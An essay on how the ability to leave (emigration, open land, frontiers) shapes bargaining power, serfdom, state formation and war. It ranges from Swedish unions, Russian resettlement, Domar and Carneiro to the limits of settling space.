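In 1909 Swedish employers locked out thousands of workers to force down wages, and the unions answered with a general strike of 300,000 workers. Municipalities with more emigration had more strikers, and more of those strikers belonged to unions. In the national elections from 1911 to 1921, 10 per cent more emigration raised turnout by about 0.8 percentage points and the left's share of the vote by about 1.2 points. Emigration also raised local spending on the poor, even in 1918, when the richest residents could still cast up to forty votes each.

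Several other explanations fit less well. Emigrants might have been the people least interested in unions, but Karadja and Prawitz still found a positive effect when they assumed that no emigrant would ever have joined one. Emigrants might have sent home American ideas, but emigration did not strengthen temperance lodges or independent churches, which had closer American ties than the unions had. Emigration might also have left the municipalities short of people, but their populations in 1890 were not noticeably smaller, because fewer residents moved elsewhere in Sweden and women had more children.

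In a 2022 comment also called *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Per Pettersson-Lidbom objected that Karadja and Prawitz had not properly allowed for internal migration or for other local differences connected with frost and distance, and that errors in the emigration records biased their estimates. He also disputed their statistical inference. This last objection has some merit, because Karadja and Prawitz studied about 2,400 municipalities but had temperature readings from only 32 weather stations. Neighbouring municipalities therefore share the same frost record, and the data provide much less independent evidence than 2,400 separate records would.

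Karadja and Prawitz had already answered an earlier version of the comment in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom* (2020). They reported two tests in which errors in the records caused no bias, and they argued that Pettersson-Lidbom's extra controls removed most of the variation the method needs. Their results held when they compared places with similar frosts. The exchange leaves the size of the effect in doubt. But even if the true effect was zero, emigration on this scale would not have made Swedish workers less willing to organize.

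### How an exit can embolden those who stay

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who dislike how an organization or a country treats them can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He described the common worry that if the most dissatisfied people leave, nobody remains to complain. In 1978, he looked at the spread of democracy after Europe's mass emigration and concluded that exit could also strengthen voice.

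Being able to leave strengthens anyone who bargains over wages, but in Sweden it probably mattered more as insurance for workers who joined unions. Employers could sack, evict and blacklist union members, and until 1885 a striker could face forced labour. Suppose a worker earns 100 a year. If he joins a union, he has an even chance of earning 120 or being blacklisted and left with odd jobs worth 40. His expected income from joining is 80, so he is better off staying out. Now suppose he could earn the equivalent of 90 in America after paying for the move. He wouldn't leave a job that pays 100, but he could emigrate if he were blacklisted. That raises his expected income from joining to 105, so he joins.

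Workers in the company town of Ljusne used emigration as insurance against their employer's retaliation in 1906. The employer, Count Walther von Hallwyl, owned every building and banned political organizing. When the local Social Democrats sent an angry telegram to the king, the company sacked their leaders, and the police threatened others with eviction. More than a hundred workers emigrated instead of giving in. Leaving was easy for many of them because people from the town had been moving to America since the 1860s. Newspapers across Sweden reported the departures, which badly damaged the count's reputation.

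Swedish unions encouraged emigration. In Stockholm they held English classes and helped members leave, and after the general strike of 1909 failed, a socialist newspaper urged workers to go. Landowners feared a shortage of labour, and army supporters a shortage of recruits. The government appointed a commission to find ways to stop emigration, and in 1913 its 21-volume report recommended improving conditions at home instead of banning people from leaving.

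If exit works as insurance, closing it should make people with little power less likely to protest, the reverse of what the safety-valve thesis predicts. In the example, the worker who can no longer go to America again expects 80 from the union and stays out of it. Closing exit may not have this effect on people who have already organized. The effect of emigration on Swedish union membership kept growing during the First World War, when few people could leave, perhaps because established unions no longer needed the threat of emigration.

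American immigration quotas in the 1920s and then the Depression ended Sweden's mass emigration. Sweden had some of the highest strike rates in the world in the 1920s, and in 1931 soldiers shot five people dead at a labour demonstration in Ådalen. In 1938 employers and unions signed a national agreement on how to handle disputes, and strikes became rare for about thirty years. Both conflict and compromise therefore followed the end of emigration, but the case is weak evidence that closure caused either. The largest strike came in 1909, while people could still leave, and the Depression and the Social Democrats' rise to power would have changed labour relations anyway.

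Emigration does not always help the people who remain press for change. Karadja and Prawitz cite research which found that emigration held back political change in Italy after the 2008 financial crisis. The threat of leaving also gives people no leverage unless someone wants them to stay. The French government was glad to be rid of the Parisians it sent to Algeria, so they could have won nothing by threatening to go.

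### Settlers instead of land reform

Russia tried to relieve rural unrest through settlement on a far larger scale than France had. In 1905 and 1906 peasants destroyed nearly 3,000 manor houses, about 15 per cent of the total. Many wanted the nobles' land, but Pyotr Stolypin, who became prime minister in 1906, refused to take it. He made it easier for peasants to own their plots individually instead of through the village, and he encouraged those with too little land to move to Siberia and the Central Asian steppe. The state offered them land, loans and cheap rail fares.

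About 3 million people crossed the Urals between 1906 and 1914, and more than 500,000 came back. The net loss was about 2.5 per cent of European Russia's roughly 100 million villagers. The number of villagers was growing by at least 1.5 million a year, so the settlers who stayed away equalled less than a fifth of the increase over those nine years. The Russian countryside became more crowded even when migration was at its height.

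Migration east had also begun to fall, from more than 600,000 people in 1908 to about 200,000 in 1911, when the harvest failed in western Siberia and more than half that number returned. Many of those who returned had sold their land before leaving, so any who had left discontented were probably more so when they came back.

Rural violence fell sharply after 1907, before most of the settlers had left. Stolypin's military courts had just executed about a thousand people, often within a day of trial, and the government had cancelled what the peasants still owed for the land they received when serfdom ended. The executions and debt relief could explain the calm even if resettlement contributed little.

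Resettlement made matters worse on the steppe. Kazakh and Kyrgyz herders lost much of their best grazing land to settlers. In 1916, when the government tried to conscript them for labour behind the front, they revolted and killed more than 2,000 settlers. Soldiers and settlers killed far more of the herders and drove many others into China. A year later, peasants in central Russia seized the nobles' estates after all. Resettlement had not removed the demand for land, though the seizures do not prove that it failed, because the war had by then destroyed the government's authority.

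Brazil's military government also preferred to move people rather than divide estates. In 1970, after visiting the Northeast during a severe drought, President Emílio Médici announced a highway across the Amazon. The government's slogan described it as bringing people without land to a land without people, although Indigenous peoples lived along the route. The government planned to settle 100,000 families beside the road within a few years, on plots of 100 hectares (about 250 acres).

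Fewer than 8,000 families had reached the colonies by the late 1970s. In 1970 the Northeast had about 16 million rural people, or some 3 million families, so the colonies took in roughly one family for every 375 there. Even if only a third of those families were landless, the settlers equalled less than 1 per cent of the region's landless families. Meeting the original target would have raised the figure to 10 per cent. Settlers struggled with malaria, poor soils and side roads that rain turned to mud. By the mid-1970s the government had lost interest in them and was favouring large cattle ranches.

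Far more people came without an official plot. The population of Rondônia, in the western Amazon, rose from 111,000 in 1970 to 1.1 million in 1991. Many of the newcomers were small farmers from southern Brazil, where machines and soybeans had replaced their labour. In this sense the frontier provided an outlet, and some migrants got farms they could not have bought at home.

Settlers in the Brazilian Amazon also came into conflict over land. Brazilian law protected titleholders, but it also gave rights to squatters who cleared and farmed unused land. Each side could hope to win by driving the other off, and ranchers hired gunmen to do it. The Pastoral Land Commission, a Catholic organization, has counted well over 1,500 killings in rural conflicts since 1985, many of them in the Amazonian state of Pará. In 1996, police there killed 19 landless people who were blocking a road to demand land.

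Protest continued in the places people were supposed to leave. In 1981 hundreds of landless families camped beside a road in Rio Grande do Sul, in Brazil's far south, and the government offered them land on the northern frontier. Most refused and demanded farms nearby. Their camp helped inspire the Landless Workers' Movement, which formed in 1984 and has occupied thousands of estates. Unlike the Swedish employers, the government wanted these families to leave, so refusing to go gave them leverage.

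### When open land makes people less free

Open land can also reduce workers' freedom. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) that open land gives landowners a reason to enslave their workers.

Suppose good land is free and a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on its own farm. Nobody will work for a landowner who pays less than 100, and a landowner who pays 100 has nothing left for himself. If the government gives all the land to nobles but lets peasants change masters, the nobles will compete for workers and pay will still rise to nearly 100. The nobles can live off the peasants only if the government stops the peasants from moving. A noble can then leave a family the 50 sacks it needs to survive and keep the other 50. Domar concluded that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three at once.

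His main example was Russia. In the sixteenth century Moscow fought long wars against Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars, and it paid many of its soldiers in land because it could not raise enough in taxes. After its armies began to conquer the Volga valley in 1552, peasants left the centre of the country for the better soil there, and the soldiers had no one to farm their estates. Magnates, who could attract workers with favours and protection, wanted peasants to remain free to move, but the lesser landholders wanted the government to stop them. The lesser landholders won, and the peasants, who had been free before 1550, were serfs a century later.

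Domar credited earlier writers with the idea, including Wakefield, who wanted to raise the price of land to similar effect. Swedish officials made the same calculation as late as 1904, when the government was considering helping poor farmers buy plots so that fewer would emigrate. The minister of agriculture openly discussed whether to keep the help small, so that the new owners would still have to work for others to make a living.

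As Domar stressed, free land does not automatically lead to serfdom. The Black Death killed so many people in fourteenth-century England that land became plentiful again, yet serfdom did not recover. Domar suggested that landowners were divided, because those who had lost many workers wanted to attract workers from other estates. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* reports a more basic objection from several economic historians, who argue that empty farms gave peasants somewhere better to go and so weakened the lords.

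Scarce labour therefore has two opposite effects. It gives lords more reason to hold workers by force, but it also makes escape more attractive. *Was Domar Right?*, by Klein and Ogilvie, tests which effect was stronger in Bohemia, using records of 11,349 villages in 1757. Lords there demanded more forced labour, on balance, where there was more land per worker, although this effect weakened as land grew more plentiful. All these villages were already under serfdom, so the result supports Domar on how hard lords will press people who can't easily leave, but it is weaker evidence about why peasants lose their freedom in the first place.

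Domar argued that as a population grows and land runs out, wages fall until a free worker costs hardly more than a slave. Owning people then becomes pointless because landowners can live on rent, and the workers "become free provided they stay poor". A closed frontier might thus end forced labour without improving how people live. Domar added that lords may keep serfs long after the free land has gone.

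Whether a frontier helps ordinary people depends a great deal on who already holds power. The economists Camilo García-Jimeno and James Robinson tested this across 21 countries in the Americas in *The Myth of the Frontier* (2009). According to the blog post *The Turner Hypothesis in Comparative Perspective* (2009), they measured how much of each country was still frontier in 1850 and how far its laws limited its rulers' power. Countries with more frontier are poorer today than those with less if their political institutions were among the worst, but richer if their institutions were better. More frontier went with more democracy everywhere, though the link was stronger where institutions were initially better.

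The sample has only 21 countries, so a few unusual ones could change these results considerably, and García-Jimeno and Robinson studied income and democracy, not riots or wars. Brazil's history shows how the pattern could arise. In 1850, two weeks after passing a law to end the slave trade, its parliament banned people from acquiring public land except by buying it. Large landowners could get around the law, but poor families could not afford to buy. Twelve years later the United States, which also had an enormous frontier, began giving farms away, offering poor settlers a cheap legal way to own land that Brazil did not.

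The United States had followed both courses within its own borders. In 1787 Congress banned slavery in the territory north of the Ohio River, and settlers there mostly built family farms. South of the river, slaveholders took over much of the new land and made enslaved people grow cotton on it. Climate and crops account for part of the difference, but Domar doubted they explained all of it, since enslaved people in the South also grew food and practised skilled trades. Open land gave white farmers in Ohio a chance of independence, but in Mississippi it made enslaved people's labour more valuable and their owners more determined to keep them.

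## What followed when all the land was taken on earth?

In the cases so far, people who ran out of land in one place could in principle find it in another. By around 1900, states had claimed nearly all the habitable land on earth, so a country that wanted more had to get it from another country. This is the closest historical parallel to a fully claimed universe, but it is a single case. There are enough smaller closures to compare, and they go back thousands of years, to when farmers settled all the land in valleys bounded by desert.

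### A world with no outside

In *The Geographical Pivot of History* (1904), the British geographer Halford Mackinder declared that the epoch begun by Columbus was over. For 400 years, Europeans had expanded against resistance he considered almost negligible, but now a state could claim hardly any new land without winning a war against another state. The world had become "a closed political system". An "explosion of social forces" had previously dissipated in the empty or weakly governed space around Europe. He expected future explosions to echo back from the far side of the globe and shatter whatever was weak. Mackinder compared the change to the difference between a shell landing in an earthwork and one landing inside a building or a ship.

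The land that Mackinder compared to an earthwork was inhabited. When Europe's conflicts spread outwards, Native Americans and Africans absorbed much of the damage, which Mackinder counted as dissipated. Distant conflicts could also already affect Europe before the system closed. In 1754 a skirmish between British colonists and French troops in the Ohio valley helped start a war that spread to Europe, India and the Philippines. Closure probably made such effects stronger or more common.

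Mackinder gave his paper as a lecture on 25 January 1904, and Butlin notes that Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur within two weeks. The consequences fit Mackinder's claim well. Russia's defeats in Manchuria helped bring on a revolution at home in 1905. They also left France without a strong ally, and Germany chose that moment to challenge France over Morocco, on the other side of the world from the fighting.

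*Mackinder's World* (American Diplomacy, 2000) interprets Mackinder as arguing that nations could no longer safely ignore distant events, which is a weaker claim than that they would fight more. Mackinder even thought statesmen were already turning from expansion to a struggle for "relative efficiency", which suggests that closure might lead countries to make better use of what they had.

Lenin argued in 1916, during the First World War, that the great powers had finished dividing the world, so land could now only pass from one owner to another. He thought a redivision was inevitable because Germany, Japan and the United States were growing much faster than Britain or France and would demand colonies to match their new strength. Rhodes had wanted colonies partly as an outlet for the unemployed, but Lenin put more weight on banks and industrial monopolies, which wanted raw materials and places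 to invest.

Lenin compiled figures for the colonies of six great powers, in millions of square kilometres:

| Power | 1876 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.5 | 33.5 |
| Russia | 17.0 | 17.4 |
| France | 0.9 | 10.6 |
| Germany | 0 | 2.9 |
| United States | 0 | 0.3 |
| Japan | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **40.4** | **65.0** |
| **Share of the world's land** | **30%** | **49%** |

Including the colonies of smaller powers, such as Belgium and the Netherlands, brings the 1914 share to 56 per cent. Most of the change happened in Africa, where colonial powers held about 11 per cent of the land in 1876 and 90 per cent in 1900.

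Lenin counted Siberia as a Russian colony and Canada as a British one, so his totals are somewhat high. The land outside the colonies was also taken. It consisted of the great powers' home territories, independent countries such as the Latin American republics, and three weak states (China, Persia and the Ottoman Empire) that Lenin expected the powers to fight over most bitterly.

### Did closure cause the First World War?

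Germany fits Lenin's argument best. It had more people than Britain, but Britain had about 16 times as much colonial land for each person at home. By 1897 other powers had taken most of the land available for colonies. That year the German foreign secretary, Bernhard von Bülow, told parliament that Germany demanded its own "place in the sun".

Morocco was one of the last territories that no European power had yet taken. In 1905 Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier and declared his support for the sultan's independence, which France was trying to end. At the conference that followed, almost no other country supported Germany. In 1911, after France sent troops to the Moroccan capital, Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir and asked for all of the French Congo as compensation. Britain warned that it would not stand aside, and for some weeks a general war seemed possible.

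The crisis ended in a trade, however. Germany accepted French control of Morocco and received more than 250,000 square kilometres of French territory in central Africa. The two powers had redivided colonial land, as Lenin expected, but without a war. With no unclaimed land to offer, France had to give up part of its own empire, and nationalists in both countries were furious.

Other colonial rivals settled their disputes peacefully. Britain and France had come close to war in 1898 over a fort on the upper Nile. In 1904 France accepted Britain's position in Egypt, and Britain gave France a free hand in Morocco. In 1907 Britain settled with Russia, its great rival in Asia, by dividing Persia into a Russian zone, a British zone and a neutral one between them. All three countries fought on the same side in 1914, though Britain should have fought the other two if a lack of free land made colonial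 rivals go to war.

Even Britain and Germany were making deals. In 1913 they drafted an agreement to divide Portugal's African colonies if Portugal had to give them up, and by June 1914 they had largely settled their quarrel over a railway to Baghdad. Portugal and the Ottoman Empire didn't have much say in these settlements, just as the Moroccans and Persians hadn't in theirs. Together, the settlements are evidence that strong owners can agree in a closed world, often at the expense of weak ones.

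The settlements also disadvantaged some strong powers. Germany challenged France in 1905 largely because the 1904 agreement had left it out. A defender of Lenin could add that the colonial agreements turned two pairs of old enemies into partners against Germany, and so helped form the alliances that made the war so large.

The war began in the Balkans. A Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, and a month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Neither country had overseas colonies. Austria-Hungary feared that Serbian nationalism would break it up, and Russia backed Serbia. German generals expected new railways and a growing army to make Russia too strong for them by about 1917. This was a commitment problem of the kind Powell described, but a closed frontier did not prevent it because Russia was growing stronger through industry and population,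 with hardly any new land.

Colonial rivalry also contributed to the crisis at Sarajevo less directly, by helping to destabilize the Balkans, and this supports Mackinder more than Lenin. As France closed in on Morocco in 1911, Italy's leaders decided to seize Libya from the Ottoman Empire before it was too late. The Ottoman army's difficulties there encouraged Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro to attack the empire in 1912. By 1913 Serbia had nearly doubled in size, which alarmed Austria-Hungary. Four of the weaker "elements" in the system, the Ottoman, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and German monarchies, had collapsed by 1922. But Balkan nationalism was much older than the Moroccan crises, and it might have caused a war without them.

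One case can't settle how much closure contributed to the war. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that closure had no effect or that it doubled the chance of a general war within fifteen years, from 20 to 40 per cent. After seeing one war, the reader should think the second possibility twice as likely as the first. That is some evidence, but the calculation overstates it, because Lenin wrote after the war had started and chose his explanation to fit it. Mackinder made his claim beforehand, though he was vague about what would happen.

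The world has also remained closed since then. It had a second, worse war after 1939, then more than seven decades in which the strongest powers mostly avoided fighting each other directly, probably mainly because of nuclear weapons. Both periods came after the world closed, so closure alone explains neither. Lenin's forecast of endless redivision among empires also failed, because most colonies became independent after 1945 and the land passed in many cases to the people who lived there.

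### Where the losers go

In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro used closure to explain why some societies developed governments that could tax and conscript people while others remained independent villages. He did not believe that villages would give up their independence voluntarily, so he thought force had to be involved. But people had fought nearly everywhere, and states had appeared in only a few places, so he looked for a condition that would make war produce states.

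In the Amazon basin, villages were usually at least 10 or 15 miles apart, even in fairly crowded areas. People fought often, for revenge, for prestige or to capture women, but seldom for land, which was plentiful. A defeated village could move to another part of the forest and farm about as well as before. The victors had no practical way to stop it from leaving, so they couldn't make it pay tribute. Villages also split easily, often before they reached 100 people. Over time, war spread villages thinly across the whole basin and kept them independent.

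On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in some 78 short valleys with mountains behind them, the sea in front and desert on both sides. At first they too could split and spread. As good land ran short, villages began to fight over it, even before they irrigated systematically. Terraces and canals added farmland, but more slowly than the population grew, and the wars got worse. A defeated village had nowhere to go. Unless the victors killed or expelled its people, it had to pay tribute, which meant growing more food, or become part of the victors' territory. Villages grew into chiefdoms, in which one chief rules several villages, and the strongest chiefdom eventually took the whole valley. Later, states in some valleys conquered others, and the Incas came to rule them all. Carneiro admitted that he had inferred much of this sequence.

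The size of the tribute depends on what the loser could get by leaving. Suppose a village grows 100 baskets of maize a year. If it could grow 95 somewhere else in the forest, it would leave rather than give up more than 5. If it could grow only 30 at the edge of the desert, a victor could demand nearly 70.

Early European travellers found large villages and powerful chiefs along the Amazon, with hundreds of miles of forest behind them, which is an obvious problem for Carneiro's theory. He replied that the river's banks and islands had much richer soil, along with fish and turtles, so groups defeated in war often submitted to stay there. A frontier can therefore be closed in practice if the land still open is much worse, as Turner had also said of the mountains and deserts of the West.

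Neighbours can enclose people as effectively as mountains can. Carneiro took this idea from Napoleon Chagnon, an anthropologist who studied the Yanomamö of Venezuela. About 10,000 of them lived in open rainforest, but villages near the centre of their territory had other villages on every side and could not easily move. These villages were larger than those at the edge, fought more often, had stronger headmen and made more alliances. This version of the theory is the closest to a fully claimed universe, where owners rather than deserts would block the way out. It also implies that the centre of a settled region closes long before the edge does.

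### Testing the theory

Archaeologists have attacked Carneiro's examples. Stocker and Xiao, in *Early State Formation* (2019), reject the theory completely, arguing that he generalized from very little data and that the earliest states in Mexico and China arose outside the regions he named. In *Answers to Critiques*, Carneiro had cited Mexico's Valley of Oaxaca, which is surrounded by mountains, as support. One of three rival chiefdoms there defeated another and then created a unified Zapotec state. Critics doubt that the valley's people were short of land at the time.

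The most damaging objection is that defeated people may not have needed to flee, because victors were not trying to rule them. Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, compared 166 societies. Subjugating people or territory was an aim of war in only 1 of the 72 societies where each village governed itself, compared with 9 of the 11 most centralized ones. Plunder was an aim in 42 of the 72, and taking land in 13. They concluded that wars of conquest are more a result of states than a cause of them.

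Some of this contrast may come from how they classified societies. A village that conquered its neighbours and kept ruling them would no longer count as a self-governing village, so the first group was bound to contain few conquerors. Their example of the New Guinea Highlands is harder to explain away. Farmers have lived there for five or six thousand years, at high density and often at war, yet no chiefdoms or states seem to have appeared before the modern state of Papua New Guinea in 1975. Zinkina and colleagues also note that European diseases and colonial wars had emptied much of Amazonia long before Carneiro worked there, so the easy escape he observed might have been recent.

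Carneiro later proposed that villages first united through alliances for protection, not through conquest. In his account, the allied villages chose war leaders, who became more reluctant after each war to give up their powers, and people lost their independence to these leaders.

Williams and Mesoudi (2024) built a computer simulation of Carneiro's argument in *A formal test using agent-based models of the circumscription theory*. Each village fights its neighbours, and its chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined resources. A group with 30 units therefore beats one with 10 three times in four. If the losers stay, the winner has 40 units and an 80 per cent chance against the next group of 10. Losers can move to any free land nearby, and are more likely to do so when it is good.

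Crowding by neighbours contributed most to the growth of hierarchies. When villages could move only to the next patch of land, the simulations usually ended with an average hierarchy level of about 8. But in the harshest landscapes, where good land was scarce, the level was 4.7 if that land lay together and 1.5 if it lay in scattered pockets. Barriers that kept villages apart also protected them from each other. When villages could move up to ten patches away, the level was between 3.3 and 4.7 in every landscape.

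The simulation assumes that victors want to rule the people they defeat, so it can't be used to answer Zinkina and colleagues' argument. But it isolates the effect of exit unusually well, because the villages' tendency to attack was the same in every run. Differences in where people could live and how far they could flee were enough to produce very different amounts of domination.

David Schönholzer and Pieter François found that states were much more likely to form where farmland was much better than the land around it, according to the blog post *The Origins of States*. Among societies that did not yet have states, those enclosed by poorer land had more organized warfare, but also more trade and more shared works such as irrigation systems and food stores. About 76 per cent of these enclosed societies had such works, against 20 per cent of comparable ones. In Egypt, signs of conflict between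 groups appear only after the state had formed. People who could not leave seem to have had more reason both to cooperate and to fight.

Egypt also offers a test over time, because the land outside the Nile valley was sometimes green enough for herding and hunting. Economists reconstructed rainfall from cave stalagmites in Oman and near Jerusalem and compared it with the reigns of Egyptian rulers between 2685 and 1140 BC. Rulers were more secure when the Nile flooded moderately and the surrounding land was dry. Wetter weather outside the valley tended to precede political instability by about ten years. The likely reason is that peasants with somewhere to go could avoid taxes or force rulers to lower them. The dates are uncertain and this is only a correlation in one country, but it fits Domar's view that rulers gain when workers can't leave.

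None of this makes a single empire inevitable. In *Historical Government* (2025), Heldring followed political communities over long periods and found that, at every level of complexity, they were at least as likely to become simpler or disappear as to stay the same or grow more complex. He also thinks researchers still need better tests of how states began. Rulers could still lose power when people had nowhere else to go, and Peru's states repeatedly broke up before the Incas united them.

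### What defeat means

Closure seems to affect what happens to the losers of a fight more reliably than how often people fight. Villages fought frequently both in the Amazon, where land was plentiful, and in New Guinea, where it wasn't. But Carneiro thought war became more frequent and more intense once people were fighting over land, and evidence from the Yanomamö and other enclosed societies suggests the same. These comparisons can't easily separate the effects of closure from those of crowding, though, since people who live close together have more chances to quarrel.

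Higher stakes don't always lead to more war, but they can make attacking worthwhile. Suppose two villages each grow 100 baskets, fighting uses up 10 of each village's baskets, and the stronger village wins three times in four. If losers can leave, the winner might take only 5 baskets from the loser. The stronger village would then gain 2.5 on average, less than the 10 it uses up by fighting. If losers can't leave, the winner might take 60, so the stronger village would gain 30 on average, or 20 after subtracting what it uses up by fighting.

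The weaker village, however, would lose 40 on average from that war (30 in tribute and 10 in fighting). Both villages would therefore do better if the weaker one handed over something between 20 and 40 without a fight. If both understand how strong they are, closure leads to tribute instead of war. Inca policy was to try persuasion before force, and many smaller states probably submitted without a battle. An archaeologist looking for burnt villages would see a peaceful period, even though the weaker side had lost its independence.

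## Could space serve as an exit, and when would it close?

American settlers took land next to land that others had already settled, so the frontier was a line people could reach, and a family that arrived too late for Ohio could go on to Iowa. Space might not have a line like this. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes launching probes from the home system straight at every reachable galaxy, because a longer flight through empty space takes more time but hardly any more fuel. On arrival, each probe would build copies of itself to settle the surrounding stars. A swarm of solar collectors that turned a third of the sun's output into usable power could launch all the probes in about six hours.

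Whoever did this would have a probe on its way to every reachable galaxy by the end of the day, although the last ones would not arrive for tens of billions of years. Latecomers would have to outrun probes already in flight. So for most people, the exit could close at the first big launch, while almost every galaxy was still empty.

### How far anyone can go

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) explains why even light can reach only some of the galaxies. In the standard model of cosmology, the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. On a map of the universe as it is today, a light beam crosses roughly 8 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, 4 billion in the next 12 and 2 billion in the 12 after that, because the space ahead keeps stretching. However long it travels, the beam never gets past a fixed distance on that map, which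 Ord puts at 16.5 billion light years.

Astronomers call this limit the cosmic event horizon. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside it, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a photograph of distant space, have already crossed it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

Probes slower than light reach far fewer galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated:

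| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Farthest reach (billion light years) | Bright galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |

These numbers are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies and partly because the probes coast after launch, slowing as space expands. Sandberg later reported that a probe launched at half the speed of light could get almost twice as far if it kept stopping to refuel and speed up again. That would put nearly seven times as many galaxies within reach.

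Delaying departure reduces the number of reachable galaxies much less than travelling slowly does. About three of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach become permanently unreachable each year. By Ord's estimates, waiting a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of them, 100 million years 2 per cent, and a billion years 20 per cent. These losses alone are therefore little reason to hurry, though competition from a rival might be.

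All this assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, which Ord says is not settled. If the acceleration stopped, there would be no limit on how many galaxies a civilization could reach. But even then the frontier would probably close, because in a large enough universe every expanding civilization would eventually meet others.

### When growth outruns the front

If a civilization's economy keeps growing, the frontier stops being much help long before anyone reaches the event horizon. A sphere of settlement that spreads at a constant speed through evenly scattered matter gains resources at a rate of 3/*t* a year, where *t* is the number of years since expansion began. After 300 years, that rate falls below 1 per cent, so demand that grows by 1 per cent a year is growing faster than the supply of resources.

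Territory per unit of demand therefore peaks in year 300. By about year 670 it is back to its year-100 level, and by year 1,000 it is only a thirtieth of the peak. Doubling the ships' speed would give everyone eight times as much territory at any given date, but 1 per cent growth would cancel that gain in about 210 years. Even a front moving at the speed of light would be only 300 light years from home in year 300, and the sphere behind it would contain about six parts in a trillion trillion of the reachable volume.

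The example overstates what the frontier could supply in some ways. It assumes that people at home can use new resources as soon as settlers reach them, although a cargo from 300 light years away would take at least 300 years to arrive. It also assumes that matter is evenly spread, but the Milky Way is a disc perhaps a couple of thousand light years thick. Once settlement had filled that thickness, it could grow only sideways, at a rate of 2/*t*. It would nearly stop at the edge of the galaxy, because the next large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away. But demand might not keep growing, and a population that chose to stay the same size would never run into this limit.

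Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. World output was doubling about every fifteen years, which over ten thousand years would multiply it by 10²⁰⁰. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his comparison of this figure with the roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms in our galaxy. At that rate, output would grow 10⁷⁰-fold in about 3,500 years. Adding the atoms of all 20 billion reachable galaxies, even if someone could deliver them instantly, would allow only about 500 more years of growth.

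An economist replying on Econlib (2009) pointed to virtual reality, which might let people keep living better without using more atoms. Hanson doubted that it could improve life that much. Owners could also get more energy from the matter they had. Ord notes that stars give off less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. An economy that doubled every fifteen years would use up this more than fiftyfold gain in less than ninety years.

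Saving fuel for later might achieve more, because computing takes less energy at lower temperatures. In 500 billion years, the universe could be cold enough for the same fuel to support up to a trillion times as much computation. Other researchers have questioned this idea, and no known hardware works at such temperatures. If the idea is right, owners in a fully claimed universe could become vastly richer by saving their fuel, without taking anything from their neighbours.

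### Running into someone else

Other civilizations could close the frontier well before the expansion of space does. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin, McCarter and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why humans seem to have appeared implausibly early in the history of the universe. It suggests that "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy, will fill the universe fairly soon, so species like ours can arise only before then. In the paper's model, each grabby civilization stops expanding when it meets another.

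In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Sandberg guessed that humans might start noticing such neighbours in a billion years or so. He likes the theory but also mentioned a more mundane explanation for our early arrival. We seem early because most of the time when life could exist is far in the future, around small red stars, but the planets of those stars may be less habitable than astronomers think. With only one civilization to study, nobody can say which explanation is right.

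In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist S. Jay Olson (2017) calculated what an expanding alien civilization would mean for humans. Olson assumed that whoever reaches a galaxy first owns it and that both sides travel equally fast. The side that starts later does badly because its information is out of date. If a civilization spreads at half the speed of light, it has already covered half the distance to Earth by the time astronomers here see it set out.

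Suppose astronomers saw a rival civilization starting to expand 3 billion light years away, and humans left at once. If both sides spread at half the speed of light, Olson's formulas give humans about 35 per cent of the territory they would have had alone. If both spread at 90 per cent of the speed of light, humans get about 6 per cent. Beyond a certain speed, travelling faster also reduces the latecomer's territory in absolute terms, because its rival travels faster too. Two such rivals at right angles in the sky would enclose humans on every side if everyone travelled faster than about 76 per cent of the speed of light.

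Galaxies that look empty may already be occupied. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without changing anything visibly from far away. Armstrong and Sandberg also thought that claiming the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Settlers in space might therefore not know that a galaxy was inhabited until they arrived, whereas the settlers who called Dakota free land knew that people lived there.

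### Who could leave?

People who leave late, in ships no faster than anyone else's, can only hope that earlier travellers missed something. A head start can put a fugitive permanently out of reach of a faster pursuer. On Ord's figures, a fleet that kept up 99 per cent of the speed of light would need a head start of about 165 million years to ensure that even a light beam could never catch it. At 99.9999 per cent, 16,500 years would be enough. Armstrong and Sandberg add that a pursuer would first have to work out which way the fugitives had gone.

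Energy would be a bigger obstacle for most groups. In one of Armstrong and Sandberg's designs, a pair of 15-tonne fusion-powered probes goes to each galaxy at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Launching one pair would take as much energy as humanity now uses in nine or ten years. The swarm of solar collectors could supply it in about 30 millionths of a second. Whoever controlled the swarm could therefore leave easily. A group they refused to help couldn't leave at all, whereas an American labourer who couldn't afford a farm could at least start saving for one.

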